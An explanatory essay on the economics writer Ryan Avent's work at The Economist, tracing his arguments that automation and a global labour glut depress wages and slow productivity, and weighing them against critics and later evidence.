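# Ryan Avent's Free Exchange writing on technology, jobs and wages

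## Avent's work at The Economist and the debate he joined

Ryan Avent is an economics writer who worked for The Economist, the London weekly, from 2007 until late 2022 or 2023. Much of his writing there was about how digital technology affects jobs and wages. He argued that labour was becoming abundant because of computers, robots and the entry of hundreds of millions of workers from poorer countries into the world economy, and that workers would feel this first as low pay and weak bargaining power. He thought mass unemployment was a lesser danger. He tried out the argument on a blog, expanded it in a signed special report in 2014 and then in a book, *The Wealth of Humans* (2016), and revisited it in a newsletter in 2019.

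Avent has an economics degree from North Carolina State University and a master's in economic history from the London School of Economics, according to Podbean's notes to an interview about the book. His training in history shows in his work, which often returns to how long British workers waited to benefit from the Industrial Revolution. Before turning to journalism, he worked as an industry analyst at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and as an economic consultant. In a farewell letter to his newsletter's readers, Avent recalls that he had written for little more than a college newspaper, the website DCist and a personal blog when Megan McArdle emailed to ask if he would try out for Free Exchange, The Economist's economics blog.

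2 Seas Agency's *Avent, Ryan* dates his start at the paper to 2007. In August 2010 the trade site Talking Biz News, in *The job of economics writers* (2010), introduced him as the man who wrote the blog. Porchlight Books' *About Ryan Avent* more carefully calls him the "primary contributor", since other people posted there too. He later moved to the weekly print column, also called Free exchange. Avent's *About me* page counts six years as its author but does not say which six. Talking Biz News reports that he went from the column to the post of trade and international economics editor after 14 years at the paper, which suggests that he changed jobs in about 2021 and began the column around 2015. The farewell letter places McArdle's email "nearly 16 years" in the past, which gives the date of his departure. He left journalism for the investment firm Select Equity Group.

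### Which texts are his

The Economist prints almost nothing under a writer's name. In its statement of editorial practice, The Economist says that it cares more about what its journalists write than who writes it, that they often collaborate on articles, and that editors rework some articles heavily. An unsigned print article is therefore hard to attribute to one person, even when people know who the columnist is.

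Special reports and blogs are exceptions to The Economist's anonymity. A special report names its author once, in the introductory lines of the opening article, and *The third great wave* (2014) includes the words "argues Ryan Avent" there. The blogs began to carry initials in January 2010, and Mother Jones' *The End of Anonymity (Sort Of)* (2010) began matching them to people, starting with R.A. for Ryan Avent. According to Adweek's *Economist Bylines Blogs*, the paper's editors justified the change by describing a blog as a place for "brief thoughts, trial balloons" and the like. A blog post that disagrees with a later book may therefore have been tentative.

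It is safest to credit Avent only with pieces that carry his name or initials, or that he has claimed as his own, and to credit everything else to The Economist. Some of the unsigned pieces are probably his, since he writes in *Ok Computer*, a newsletter of November 2019, that he did a lot of the writing about artificial intelligence and jobs in the 2010s, much of it in The Economist. The Economist's briefing *The onrushing wave* (2014) covers much of the same ground as the special report that followed nine months later. Avent may well have contributed to the briefing, but under this rule it is credited to The Economist, as is *Robocolleague* (2013), a print article on robots and employment.

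In *Learning ecosystems*, Christian quotes an Economist piece titled "Luddite legacy", which blamed America's joblessness on a "precipitous and permanent change" caused by too much technological progress. Avent's initialled post on the same subject, which survives in a reprint, *Technological unemployment* (2012), blamed mostly weak demand, meaning too little spending to employ everyone who wants work at current wages. Attributing every Economist article about robots to Avent would make him seem to take both sides.

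Avent did not write every print column either. Soumaya Keynes also wrote for it after joining *The Economist* in June 2015, according to a biography of her. Avent's newsletter, *The Bellows*, which he launched on October 22nd 2019, confirms that he wrote a few of the columns, because some issues told subscribers what "this week's column" was about.

| Date | Text | Credit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
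| Late 2011, reprinted May 2012 | Free Exchange blog post on the book *Race Against the Machine* | Avent | Initials R.A. |
| March 2013 | *Robocolleague*, print article | The Economist | Unsigned |
| January 18th 2014 | *The onrushing wave*, print briefing | The Economist | Unsigned |
| October 4th 2014 | *The third great wave*, special report | Avent | Named in the opening article |
| 2016 | *The Wealth of Humans*, book | Avent | His name |
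| November 21st 2019 | *Ok Computer*, newsletter | Avent | His name |
| Same week | Print column on a dispute in development economics | Avent | "This week's column" in the newsletter |
| Week of January 10th 2020 | Print column on the American Economic Association's annual meeting | Avent | "This week's column" in the newsletter |

### The economists' standard answer

The worry itself is old. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes gave it the name "technological unemployment", by which he meant joblessness that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to pass. Most economists since have been more relaxed than Keynes, and The Economist's briefing sets out their reasoning, which runs in steps:

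1. A machine allows the same workers to make more, or fewer workers to make the same amount. Productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked, goes up.
2. The gain turns into somebody's income. The workers who stay may earn more, the owner may take a bigger profit, or prices may fall and leave customers with money to spare.
3. Whoever has the extra income spends it, or invests it in firms that want to expand.
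4. The spending creates demand for other goods and services, and the firms that supply them hire the people whom the machine displaced.

Farming is the usual example. Avent notes in his special report that in 1900 about 40% of Americans worked in agriculture and food took just over 40% of the typical household budget. Over the next century, machines brought farm employment below 5% in most rich countries and food became far cheaper. Households spent the savings on other things, and farmers' children took jobs producing them.

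Anyone who thinks a farmhand displaced by a machine must stay idle commits what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any job a machine does is lost for good. In *The Machines and Us*, Peter Frase (2011), a left-wing writer who reviewed the automation literature at the time, points out that people could share a smaller amount of work by each working less, and that in any case nobody has found a limit to the occupations human societies can invent.

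The long record supports the economists. By the briefing's figures, real incomes in Britain scarcely doubled between the start of the common era and 1570, tripled by 1875, and more than tripled again by 1975, while industry employed a rapidly growing population. But the briefing also reports that British real wages grew imperceptibly from 1770 to 1830. The four steps have no set timing, so somebody who lost a trade in 1790 could have died before the fourth one arrived. They also imply only that displaced workers will find jobs, not that those jobs will pay well, and this gap interested Avent.

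Pay brings in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital. It links productivity to wages by simple arithmetic, provided that both are measured in the same prices:

average hourly pay = labour share × output per hour

Suppose an hour's work produces $60 of output and workers receive 65% of it, so average pay is $39. If new machines raise output to $66 an hour while the labour share slips to 60%, average pay rises to $39.60. Productivity has then risen by 10% and pay by about 1.5%. A few very high earners can also pull up the average while the typical worker gets no raise. The briefing describes a milder version of this shift across the world since the 1980s, with owners of capital taking a growing share of income, and cites research attributing it to the increasing appeal of replacing labour with machines.

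In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked in a book review that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth. The spread of computers without a matching rise in productivity growth became known as the Solow paradox. According to the special report, the paradox was interrupted only once, between 1996 and 2004. Sceptics about automation can use it as a test. If machines were replacing people in large numbers, output per worker should have been rising rapidly, but it was not.

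### The debate of 2011 to 2013

The argument revived in October 2011 with a short e-book, *Race Against the Machine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. American unemployment was still high after the financial crisis, and the typical income had stagnated for much longer. Brynjolfsson and McAfee held that digital technology was displacing workers faster than the economy could find new uses for them, which is close to Keynes's definition of technological unemployment. Frase picks out three mechanisms in the book: technology favours skilled workers over unskilled ones, creates "superstar" markets in which a few winners take nearly everything, and raises the returns to capital relative to labour.

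They expected more of this because computing was progressing so quickly, which they illustrated with the fable of a king who agrees to pay for a chessboard in rice: one grain on the first square, two on the second, four on the third. The first 32 squares take about 4.3 billion grains, and the 33rd takes that many again. They thought computing was just entering the second half of the board. Their favourite evidence was Google's driverless cars, because well-regarded economists had written a few years earlier that a computer could not master driving in traffic. Frase doubted the extrapolation because particular technologies tend to follow an S-shaped curve, improving fast in the middle and then levelling off, as air travel did. He also saw that the book's argument didn't depend on it, because firms had barely begun to use the computers they already had.

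The book also contains a direct challenge to the standard answer. A passage that Econlib (2011) quotes describes technical change that raises the incomes of skilled workers and lowers those of the unskilled. The skilled may save their extra income or take more leisure, while the unskilled lose their jobs and drop out of the labour force. Total demand may then fall, which breaks the chain at its third step, in which somebody spends the money.

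Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, had published nearly the opposite diagnosis that same year in *The Great Stagnation*, arguing that innovation outside computing had been slow since 1973 and that this had held incomes back. In *Race Against the Machine and TGS, a comparison* (2011), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he agreed that the gains from information technology had largely passed ordinary workers by. But he pointed out that the technology had done most for productivity between 1995 and 1998, which were very good years for wages, and that the worst job losses had come when output was falling. He could not see how the race against the machine fitted with the business cycle at all. This is a strong objection to blaming robots for the unemployment of 2011, but a weaker one to *Race Against the Machine*'s account of incomes that had stagnated for decades, through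 booms as well as slumps.

Others differed on the long-term outlook for jobs. Peter Diamond, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, told MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* that he did not expect technology to cause permanently high unemployment, though he thought the jobs under threat had moved up the income scale. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, expected technological unemployment to keep rising, and in *The Rise of the Robots* (2013) he suggested that people take the gains from technology as leisure.

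In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation over the next decade or two. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they had judged 70 occupations by hand, then trained a statistical model on those judgments to score some 700 occupations by the abilities each requires. Avent's special report correctly gives the result as a share of employment. The Economist's briefing gives it as 47% of occupational categories, which is a different quantity because categories vary widely in how many workers they hold. The estimate concerned what computers might become able to do, not whether firms would find it worthwhile to use them. According to the briefing, Nissan relied heavily on robots in Japan and on cheap labour in India.

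Later estimates were much lower. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, which vary a great deal within one occupation. They found about 9% of jobs at high risk, both in America and on average across the OECD countries. A 2018 OECD study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put the share at 14% across 32 countries. All of these estimates are now dated, because they are based on the technology of the 2010s, before large language models. The gap between 9% and 47% shows how much the results depended on whether researchers scored whole occupations or individual tasks.

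Avent found the arguments of these years "dismally familiar". *Ok Computer* lists the usual replies to anyone who raised the subject: people had feared technological unemployment for centuries and had always been wrong; if this time was different, mass unemployment and fast productivity growth ought to be visible; and talk of robots distracted from the real problem in the labour market, which varied with the speaker. After the financial crisis, many economics writers thought the real problem was weak demand, and in 2011 Avent largely agreed.

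## What he argued before the book, 2011 to 2014

In a late 2011 blog post, Avent accepted part of the argument of *Race Against the Machine*. He blamed weak demand for most of the slump but thought technology helped explain the much longer stagnation of pay. As a remedy, he prioritized new business models over education.

The slump and the stagnation were hard to distinguish. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Race Against The Machine*, a review of the book of the same name, noted that the 2000s were the first decade since the Great Depression with no net job growth in America. But that decade began near the top of a boom and ended in a deep recession, so the figure reflects both problems.

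His ranking of the remedies is defensible. A course can prepare someone for a job only after a firm has found a way to make money from that job. If firms have not yet found work for the people computers displace, extra graduates will mostly compete for the same openings.

### The dispute over stalled innovation

Technology can explain stagnant pay in this way only if it is advancing, and Cowen and others thought it had slowed badly. Cowen thought this was because America had used up its easy gains, such as cheap land and the schooling of children who would once have had none. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University made a fuller case. He identified three industrial revolutions, which Econlib (2012) summarised as steam and railways between 1750 and 1830; electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, chemicals and much else between 1870 and 1900; and computers, the web and mobile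 phones since 1960. Gordon thought computers had done far less for living standards than the inventions of the late 19th century.

The Bush Center describes a choice he liked to give audiences. They could keep everything invented before 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop and indoor toilets, and lose everything invented since, or they could keep their iPhones and Facebook and give up running water. People laughed because the answer was so obvious. The choice is a good test of which inventions matter most to a household, but it compares one decade's inventions with those of all previous history, so people were bound to choose the older ones.

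In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) also argued that six headwinds would cut America's long-run growth to half or less of its 1860–2007 rate of 1.9% a year, even if innovation continued at the pace of the two decades before 2007. The six were demography, education, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and debt. In his 2014 follow-up, *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, he reduced them to four and forecast annual growth of 0.9% in output per person and 0.4% in the real incomes of the bottom 99%.

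Avent answered the sceptics in an essay for *Our work here is done*, which Stian Westlake (2014) edited for Nesta, a British innovation charity. He began with their "kitchen test", which compares kitchens from different periods. A 1960s kitchen already had plumbing, a refrigerator and most of today's appliances, while one from half a century earlier had an icebox and perhaps no tap. The sceptics saw this as clear evidence that progress had slowed. Avent replied that kitchen gadgets had their biggest effect outside the kitchen. The share of married American women working outside the home rose from 25% in 1950 to 60% in 2000. He cited an estimate that household appliances accounted for nearly half of that increase, or about 17 percentage points.

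Avent concluded from this that, as a rule of thumb, powerful technologies force societies to reorganize, so a calm society is probably one whose technology has stalled. But upheaval is poor evidence of fast innovation unless someone can trace it to a particular machine, as Avent did with the appliances, because banking crises and wars also cause upheaval.

The car was his best example. A Model T could do 40 miles an hour and had a range of 170 miles, but that was of little use when streets were full of pedestrians and there was nowhere to buy fuel. Over the following century people built the roads, filling stations and suburbs that made the car valuable. American suburbs also made racial segregation easier. Gordon had dismissed driverless cars in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2012 because a passenger gets to the same shop either way, and because deaths per mile had already fallen tenfold since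 1950. Avent thought Gordon was badly wrong about safety, since some 30,000 Americans a year still died on the roads. But he agreed that safety would not make the invention revolutionary, because few people stay at home for fear of a crash. He was more interested in the possibility that driverless cars could do away with traffic signals, run errands with nobody inside and deliver goods so cheaply that people would change where they lived.

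This is a sensible way to judge an invention, but the judgment is very hard to check in advance. Avent expected a "stupendously reliable" driverless car within a few years. Waymo did not open a taxi service without safety drivers to the general public until 2020, in part of the Phoenix area, and cities have not yet been rebuilt around such cars.

In his special report for The Economist that October, Avent added an argument about timing. If the inventions of the late 19th century were so much better than computers, he reasoned, growth should have been fastest when they were new, but it was not.

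| Period | Growth in American output per person, a year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1939 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 1939–2000 | 2.7% | 26 |
| 2000–2013 | 0.9% | 77 |

The comparison does show that a slow decade or two does not prove that technology is weak, since electric light and cars were spreading during the slow years before 1939. But it does not refute Gordon, who also believed that great inventions take about a century to have their full effect. He dated the slowdown to around 1970, when America had finished installing them, and a single average for 1939 to 2000 hides it. The choice of years also matters, because about one in six American workers was unemployed in 1939 and part of the later growth came from putting them back to work.

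Output per person also falls when fewer people have jobs, even if those still working are no less productive. Elsewhere in the special report Avent says that "real output per person" rose by nearly 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2011. That cannot be the same measure, and he almost certainly means output per hour worked. If so, a good part of the weak growth after 2000 came from people working less, as would happen if demand were weak.

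Avent reports the economist John Fernald's finding that the productivity slowdown had nothing to do with the housing bust or the financial crisis, and that it was concentrated in industries that make computers and software or use them heavily. Gordon would expect that pattern if the computer boom had run its course. But Fernald allowed that growth could jump again, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Productivity lost?* (2014). Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, argued in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013) that the sceptics had mistaken political failures, in managing demand and sharing out income, for a failure of innovation.

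Gordon and Avent made similar forecasts for the typical worker. Gordon counted inequality among his headwinds, and Avent would soon make it central to his argument. Cowen had also moved closer to their view. By the time of the special report, he expected technology to let talented and conscientious people join a well-paid elite, and feared that the other 85–90% of the population might find little to do.

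### A skilled few and the rest

Avent argues in the special report that digital technology is dividing a small, skilled and wealthy group from everyone else. Earlier technologies had usually raised wages broadly. He illustrates the difference with a line of taxis in Gothenburg, a short drive from where Volvo was testing a self-driving car. Motor cars put horse breeders and carriage makers out of work. They also made drivers more productive, because a driver could serve more customers over longer distances, but a driverless car has no driver to share in the gain.

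Avent's wage figures are bleak for some countries and only disappointing for others. Average real wages hardly rose in Italy or Japan over the two decades to 2012, and grew by 0.6% a year in Germany, 1% in America and 1.5% in Britain. At the British rate, wages rise by more than a third over 21 years. But these are averages, and Avent says most workers' pay was flat or falling while the highest earners' pay soared.

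His main evidence was the fall in the labour share. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed a stable labour share among the basic facts of economic growth, and textbooks did the same for decades. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman of the University of Chicago found that the share had fallen across the world by about five percentage points since the early 1980s, to just over half of national income. It fell within industries and in fast-growing poorer countries such as China, so they doubted that trade was the main cause. They attributed at least half of the decline to a steep fall in the price of capital goods, especially computers.

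Cheaper machines do not automatically reduce labour's share, because a firm that buys more of them also pays less for each. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. The arithmetic starts from an identity:

capital income ÷ labour income = (cost of capital ÷ wage) × (capital ÷ labour)

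Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 1.25. At that value, a 10% fall in the relative cost of capital would lead firms to use about 14% more capital per worker, and a labour share of 65% would fall to about 64.4%. If the elasticity were 0.6, firms would use only 6.5% more capital per worker, and the labour share would rise to about 66%.

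Later research has weakened this explanation. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies that cheaper computers should have raised labour's share there. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, found that the decline largely disappeared in big rich economies other than America once they adjusted for differences in how countries count housing and the self-employed. David Autor and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, traced much of America's decline to the growth of firms that pay out little of their revenue in wages. Digital technology may have helped those firms grow, so Avent could be partly right for a different reason.

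One of his sources also suggested a different cause. He cites Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Aysegul Sahin for their finding that American labour would have lost even more ground if the pay of a few high earners had not soared. In the same study, *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), they named the offshoring of labour-intensive work as a leading possible cause.

Labor's share of income in America has continued to fall. Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, estimated that the share in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses a narrower measure covering only businesses outside farming, reported 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. Avent's claim that workers were getting a smaller share of income now looks strong for America but doubtful for the rich world as a whole.

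Some of what capital gained went to landlords. Avent cites an estimate by Thomas Piketty, a French economist who studies inequality, that rising property values made up nearly all of the recent growth in wealth in some economies. The median home cost about 2.4 times the median household income in Harris County, which includes most of greater Houston, and about seven times in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley. Houston approved more than 51,000 new homes in 2013, and San Jose fewer than 8,000. Planning rules could therefore shut workers out of the best labour markets even without automation.

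Avent explained which jobs were disappearing by using an approach that Autor and Daron Acemoglu had pioneered at MIT, which treats an occupation as a set of tasks. A welder who makes the same joins all day and a bookkeeper who enters standard figures do work that a programmer can break into steps, and both used to earn middling pay. Cleaning a cluttered office and advising a patient are much harder to automate. In rich countries, middle-paid jobs therefore began to shrink as a share of employment in the early 1990s, while high-paid and low-paid work grew, a pattern economists call polarisation.

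By Avent's own account, however, the share of high-skilled jobs also fell in the 2000s and only the least-skilled work boomed, so employment shifted towards the bottom rather than polarising. Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt (2013) had made this objection in *Don't Blame the Robots*, adding that shifts between occupations explained little of the growth in wage inequality. Avent in effect responds by narrowing the group of workers who did well. He cites Peter Cappelli of the University of Pennsylvania, who found that most developed economies were creating too few suitable jobs for their graduates, and notes that the pay advantage of American graduates had held up mainly because of people with advanced degrees.

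He extended the argument to poor countries, which had usually grown richer by moving farm workers into factories. Arvind Subramanian, an Indian economist, found that reliance on manufacturing was peaking at ever lower incomes. South Korea reached its peak in 1988 at just over $10,000 a person, Indonesia in 2002 at just under $6,000 and India in 2008 at just over $3,000, all adjusted for prices. Dani Rodrik, a development economist, called this "premature deindustrialisation". Avent offered two explanations. Cheap communications allowed firms to spread a supply chain across borders, so a country could gain assembly work quickly and lose it again as soon as wages rose. Machines were also replacing assemblers. At the Longhua plant in Shenzhen run by Foxconn, an electronics maker, perhaps a tenth of the staff were engineers working on automation.

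The Indian figure deserves some caution, since six years is a short time to judge whether a country has passed its peak. In *The Importance of Manufacturing in Economic Development* (2017), Nobuya Haraguchi, Charles Fang Chin Cheng and Eveline Smeets found that manufacturing's share of jobs and output had not fallen in developing countries taken together. Manufacturing had instead become concentrated in a few very populous countries, above all China. The problem is just as real for a government in Africa or South Asia, but competition from China explains it at least as well as robots do.

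### The briefing of January 2014

The Economist had already drawn a similar warning from history in "The onrushing wave". It argued that British wages barely grew from 1770 to 1830 because productivity rose in only a few industries. Wages caught up with productivity late in the 19th century, once the gains had spread through the economy.

A rival explanation would suit Avent's thesis better. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, with much of the difference going to profits. If the briefing is right, workers mostly have to wait for a technological revolution to spread, whereas on Allen's figures they can miss out even while it is raising output per worker.

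The briefing also argued that the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person will take a job, rises as a country gets richer if the government keeps the incomes of the jobless close to the average standard of living. A British labourer in 1800 who refused factory work risked going hungry, but a modern worker may have savings, unemployment benefit or a disability allowance, and can turn down a bad job. On this view, as the reservation wage rises, more people find work unattractive and firms have more reason to replace workers with machines.

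A high reservation wage would leave people out of work, whereas Avent's special report stresses that people compete for poorly paid jobs, at wages so low that firms have little reason to automate. Both effects can operate at once, on different workers. But the briefing's emphasis on welfare is hard to reconcile with the facts it reports. Employment was reaching new highs in Britain and Germany, while labour-force participation in America, which is not known for generous benefits, was at its lowest since 1978.

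### From weak demand to too many workers

In 2011 Avent explained the slump and the long stagnation of pay separately. By early 2014 he was joining the two explanations. Outside the Beltway's *The End of Work?* quotes at length from an R.A. post that draws on research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu. They found that about 92% of the loss of middle-skill, routine jobs in America since the mid-1980s took place during a recession or within a year of one. This partly answers Cowen's complaint that the race against the machine did not fit the business cycle, though the evidence covers only three recessions. Firms may put off reorganising while sales are good, then find they can manage without the old jobs when a slump forces them to cut staff.

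Avent then argues that people who lose those jobs move up into new work if they have enough skill, while the rest compete for low-skilled jobs and push down the pay. Better machines raise the level of skill needed to move up, and more schooling increases the number of workers who reach it. Automation helps most workers at first, because machines do few tasks and people do the many others that richer customers want. As machines take over more tasks, fewer people do work that gains from the next improvement. The argument assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it weakens if people keep inventing new ones.

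Avent had also grown less hopeful about new business models, the remedy he preferred in 2011. The special report devotes an article to them, with Etsy, an online market for crafts, as a leading example. Etsy had about a million sellers, and 18% of them told the company that selling there was their full-time job. But its sales for the year were $1.35 billion, or $1,350 a seller. Even if the full-time sellers had made all those sales, they would have averaged $7,500 each before costs. Avent concluded that such ventures were unlikely to make up for the disruption. Still, he expected that in a generation most people who wanted work would probably find it.

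## Why he thought automation could go with slow productivity growth

When Avent published *The Wealth of Humans* in 2016, employment in America and Britain was growing month after month. He had expected most people to keep finding work, but critics argued that replacing people with machines should raise output per worker. Yet American output per hour grew by only 1% a year from 2004 to 2016, down from 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to the Star Tribune's *Economists grapple with the future of the labor market* (2018), a reprint of an Economist article.

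In Prospect's *Droids won't steal your job; they could make you rich* (2017), Duncan Weldon wrote that in a true robot revolution "we would see surging capital expenditure and soaring productivity". Business investment was weak and productivity growth had slowed to a crawl, so he concluded that robots "aren't taking our jobs fast enough". In a post excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* (2017), the Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman found it "peculiar" that people feared robots while bemoaning stalled productivity.

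Avent's reply quotes both men and links to the journalist Matthew Yglesias. In a July 2015 article, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015), Yglesias had written that accelerating automation caused none of America's recent economic problems, and that readers should "be terrified" that robots would not take their jobs. According to Penguin's *The Wealth of Humans* page, Weldon wrote the warm review of the book in Prospect's *Books in brief*.

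The objection assumes that productivity growth measures how fast technology replaces people, as the Washington think-tank CEPR (2015) spelled out. Avent thought this was wrong because it ignores what those people do next.

### From the labour glut to the 2017 essay

Avent gave a short version of his answer in his 2014 special report for The Economist. According to the McKinsey Global Institute, non-farm employment rose by about 1.1 billion worldwide between 1980 and 2010, and about 900m of those jobs were in developing countries. With so many low-skilled workers available, firms could keep pay low and had little reason to invest in labour-saving machines. Avent called the result "a cycle of self-limiting productivity growth".

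*The Wealth of Humans* builds a much longer argument around this labour glut. In an article about the book, extracted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Avent lists three causes of labour abundance: automation, globalisation and the rising productivity of a highly skilled few, who can do work that once employed many others. The book also argues that a modern company's most valuable asset is its know-how, and that bosses, financiers and landowners in thriving cities collect most of the return on it. Robert VerBruggen, who reviewed the book in The American Conservative's *Our Workless Future*, found it scattered but full of insights. He highlighted the point that automation in some industries can make labour so cheap that firms elsewhere don't bother to automate.

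Asked about productivity in a 2017 Social Europe interview titled *The Wealth of Humans*, Avent said, for example, that a shop with cheap cashiers doesn't need to automate its tills, and that a warehouse with plenty of willing workers doesn't need robots to stock the shelves.

Avent made this argument most fully in March 2017, in *How Low-Paying Jobs and Weak Safety Nets Reduce Innovation and Productivity*. He asks readers to imagine a robot that could do the work of 30% of the workforce. Most of the displaced workers would look for other jobs, because they would have bills to pay and no adequate benefits to live on, so employment would fall by less than 30%. Few would have scarce skills, so they would compete with many other people for low-skilled work, and pay would fall.

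Pay would keep falling until some people gave up on work, or until employers found it worthwhile to hire them for tasks of very little value. Avent's example is the fifth landscape worker on the household staff of a rich tech magnate. As such jobs multiply, they lower average output per worker. Low pay also gives firms less reason to buy machines that already exist. Firms that put off using a machine don't learn how to improve it, so some later productivity gains never happen.

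Avent argues that low wages can discourage firms from automating even though the price of computing has fallen much further than the price of labour, because the hardware is the cheap part. Firms also need expensive intangible capital, which is the know-how, software and organisation required to use new machines profitably. He compares computers to James Watt's steam engine, which businesses first used in the few places where labour was expensive and energy cheap. It spread to places with lower wages only after engineers had improved it.

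### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose 100 workers make 10 units each, and a machine then displaces 20 of them without lowering output. The effect on productivity depends heavily on where those 20 workers go.

| What the 20 displaced workers do | Total output | People working | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Stay idle | 1,000 | 80 | 12.5 |
| Take jobs making 10 units each | 1,200 | 100 | 12 |
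| Take jobs making 3 units each | 1,060 | 100 | 10.6 |
| Take jobs making nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Avent is right that the same machine can produce a large gain in productivity or a small one. If displaced workers used to move into jobs as good as their old ones but now move into poor ones, the gain shrinks from 20% to 6%. But productivity can't fall below its starting point in this way, because the original output is still being produced and the displaced workers can only add to it. Faster automation doesn't slow growth either. If the machine displaces 40 workers and they then make 3 units each, output per worker rises to 11.2 units.

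Krugman reached a similar result after reading the essay. Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, explains his model in Noahpinion's *Robuts takin' jerbs* (2017). Firms can make the same good using either many machines or many people. If only the machine-heavy technique improves, wages fall and more people work with the other technique, much as Avent describes. But when the machines improve faster, economy-wide productivity also grows faster. To get slower growth, Smith had to assume that the technique using people had stopped improving. In that case the underlying cause is a slowdown in technology, which is close to what Avent's critics believed.

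So the claim that cheap labour deters investment has to explain the rest of the slowdown. A firm's gain from automating a job is the wage minus the cost of having a machine do it. If a worker costs $15 an hour and a machine $12, the firm saves $3. A 10% fall in the wage, to $13.50, halves the saving. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) credits the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo with a formal version from 2018, in which falling wages discourage further automation and so stabilise it.

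That stability is awkward for Avent's argument. Noahpinion points out that if low pay slows automation, fewer workers lose their jobs, and pay should start to recover. The process might explain a few bad years, but explaining decades of stagnant pay requires something else that keeps wages down.

### The driverless lorry

Avent suggested one such force in his newsletter in 2019, though not as a reply to Smith. He imagined that a firm could already buy a lorry that drove itself on almost any route, and that every regulatory problem had been solved. He thought most firms would still wait, because their old lorries would still work, the new ones would be expensive, and managers would need time to reorganise the business around the new ones. Firms like Amazon, with plenty of money and a great deal to ship, would go first, he thought.

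Drivers would suffer straight away, however, because employers could threaten to replace them, making it harder for them to demand better pay or conditions. The best drivers might leave for other work, which could even make haulage less productive for a while. Much later, machines would displace most drivers and productivity would soar. Avent describes the unused machines as a "reservoir of quasi-labour" that firms can draw on when it suits them.

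This improves on the 2017 essay. If the mere availability of a machine holds down pay, wages can stay low without a steady stream of layoffs, and Smith's objection is much weaker. But the argument also becomes harder to test, since a machine that nobody has bought doesn't appear in figures for investment or productivity. It could still be tested with pay data, because drivers' wages should fall behind those of similar workers once driverless lorries become a credible threat, and before many drivers lose their jobs.

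### Whether cheap labour delays machines

Avent relied on the Industrial Revolution for evidence. British wages were high compared with wages on the continent and with the price of British energy, so British firms had good reason to develop machines that burned fuel and saved labour. Robert Allen is the best-known defender of this explanation. Others give more credit to Britain's many skilled mechanics, and some research has found that industry began in places with more craftsmen rather than higher wages.

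Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022) tested this idea in *Fighting for Growth*. During the wars with France from 1793 to 1815, the army and navy took 10–14% of the adult male workforce. Captains of large warships often seized men near where they could anchor, which depended on the depth of the water and had little to do with farmers' interest in machinery. Coastal parishes closer to these anchorages lost more men and adopted labour-saving machines, such as threshers, faster. Recruitment did not speed up the adoption of machines that created extra work, such as turnip cutters. Losing men had a stronger effect where trained mechanics were plentiful, which fits Avent's point about know-how.

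The same study quotes a reply from Burnham, in Buckinghamshire, to an official survey of 1832. A threshing machine there did ten months' work in two, and farmers immediately employed fewer hands, yet wages did not fall. This need not contradict Avent, who held that automation leads to poverty more than to unemployment only where benefits are thin. Labourers in England could claim poor relief in their home parish, so they may have had less need to accept any job at any wage.

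There is also good modern evidence that firms develop less automation when labour is cheap. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) compared machinery patents from 3,236 firms between 1997 and 2011 with wages in the countries where each firm's customers were. A 1% rise in low-skilled wages led to 2–5% more automation patents two years later, and to no change in patents for other machinery. At that rate, if low-skilled pay were 10% lower, firms would file roughly 19–41% fewer automation patents. After Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003–05 increased the supply of labour and reduced its cost, foreign firms that depended more on German customers filed fewer automation patents.

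Hémous and colleagues also cite studies in which tighter supplies of farm labour, or higher minimum wages in China, led employers to mechanise. The evidence shows that cheap labour slows automation, which is the best-supported part of Avent's argument, but it does not show that automation made the labour cheap.

His other British case has the same gap. Between 2007 and 2013 real wages in Britain fell sharply, employment held up and productivity was very weak. In his introduction to the 2014 Nesta collection, Westlake credits Avent with identifying a "low-wage, low-productivity trap", in which British firms hired cheap workers instead of investing in automation. But the special report attributes the fall in real wages to high inflation, and robots had little to do with it.

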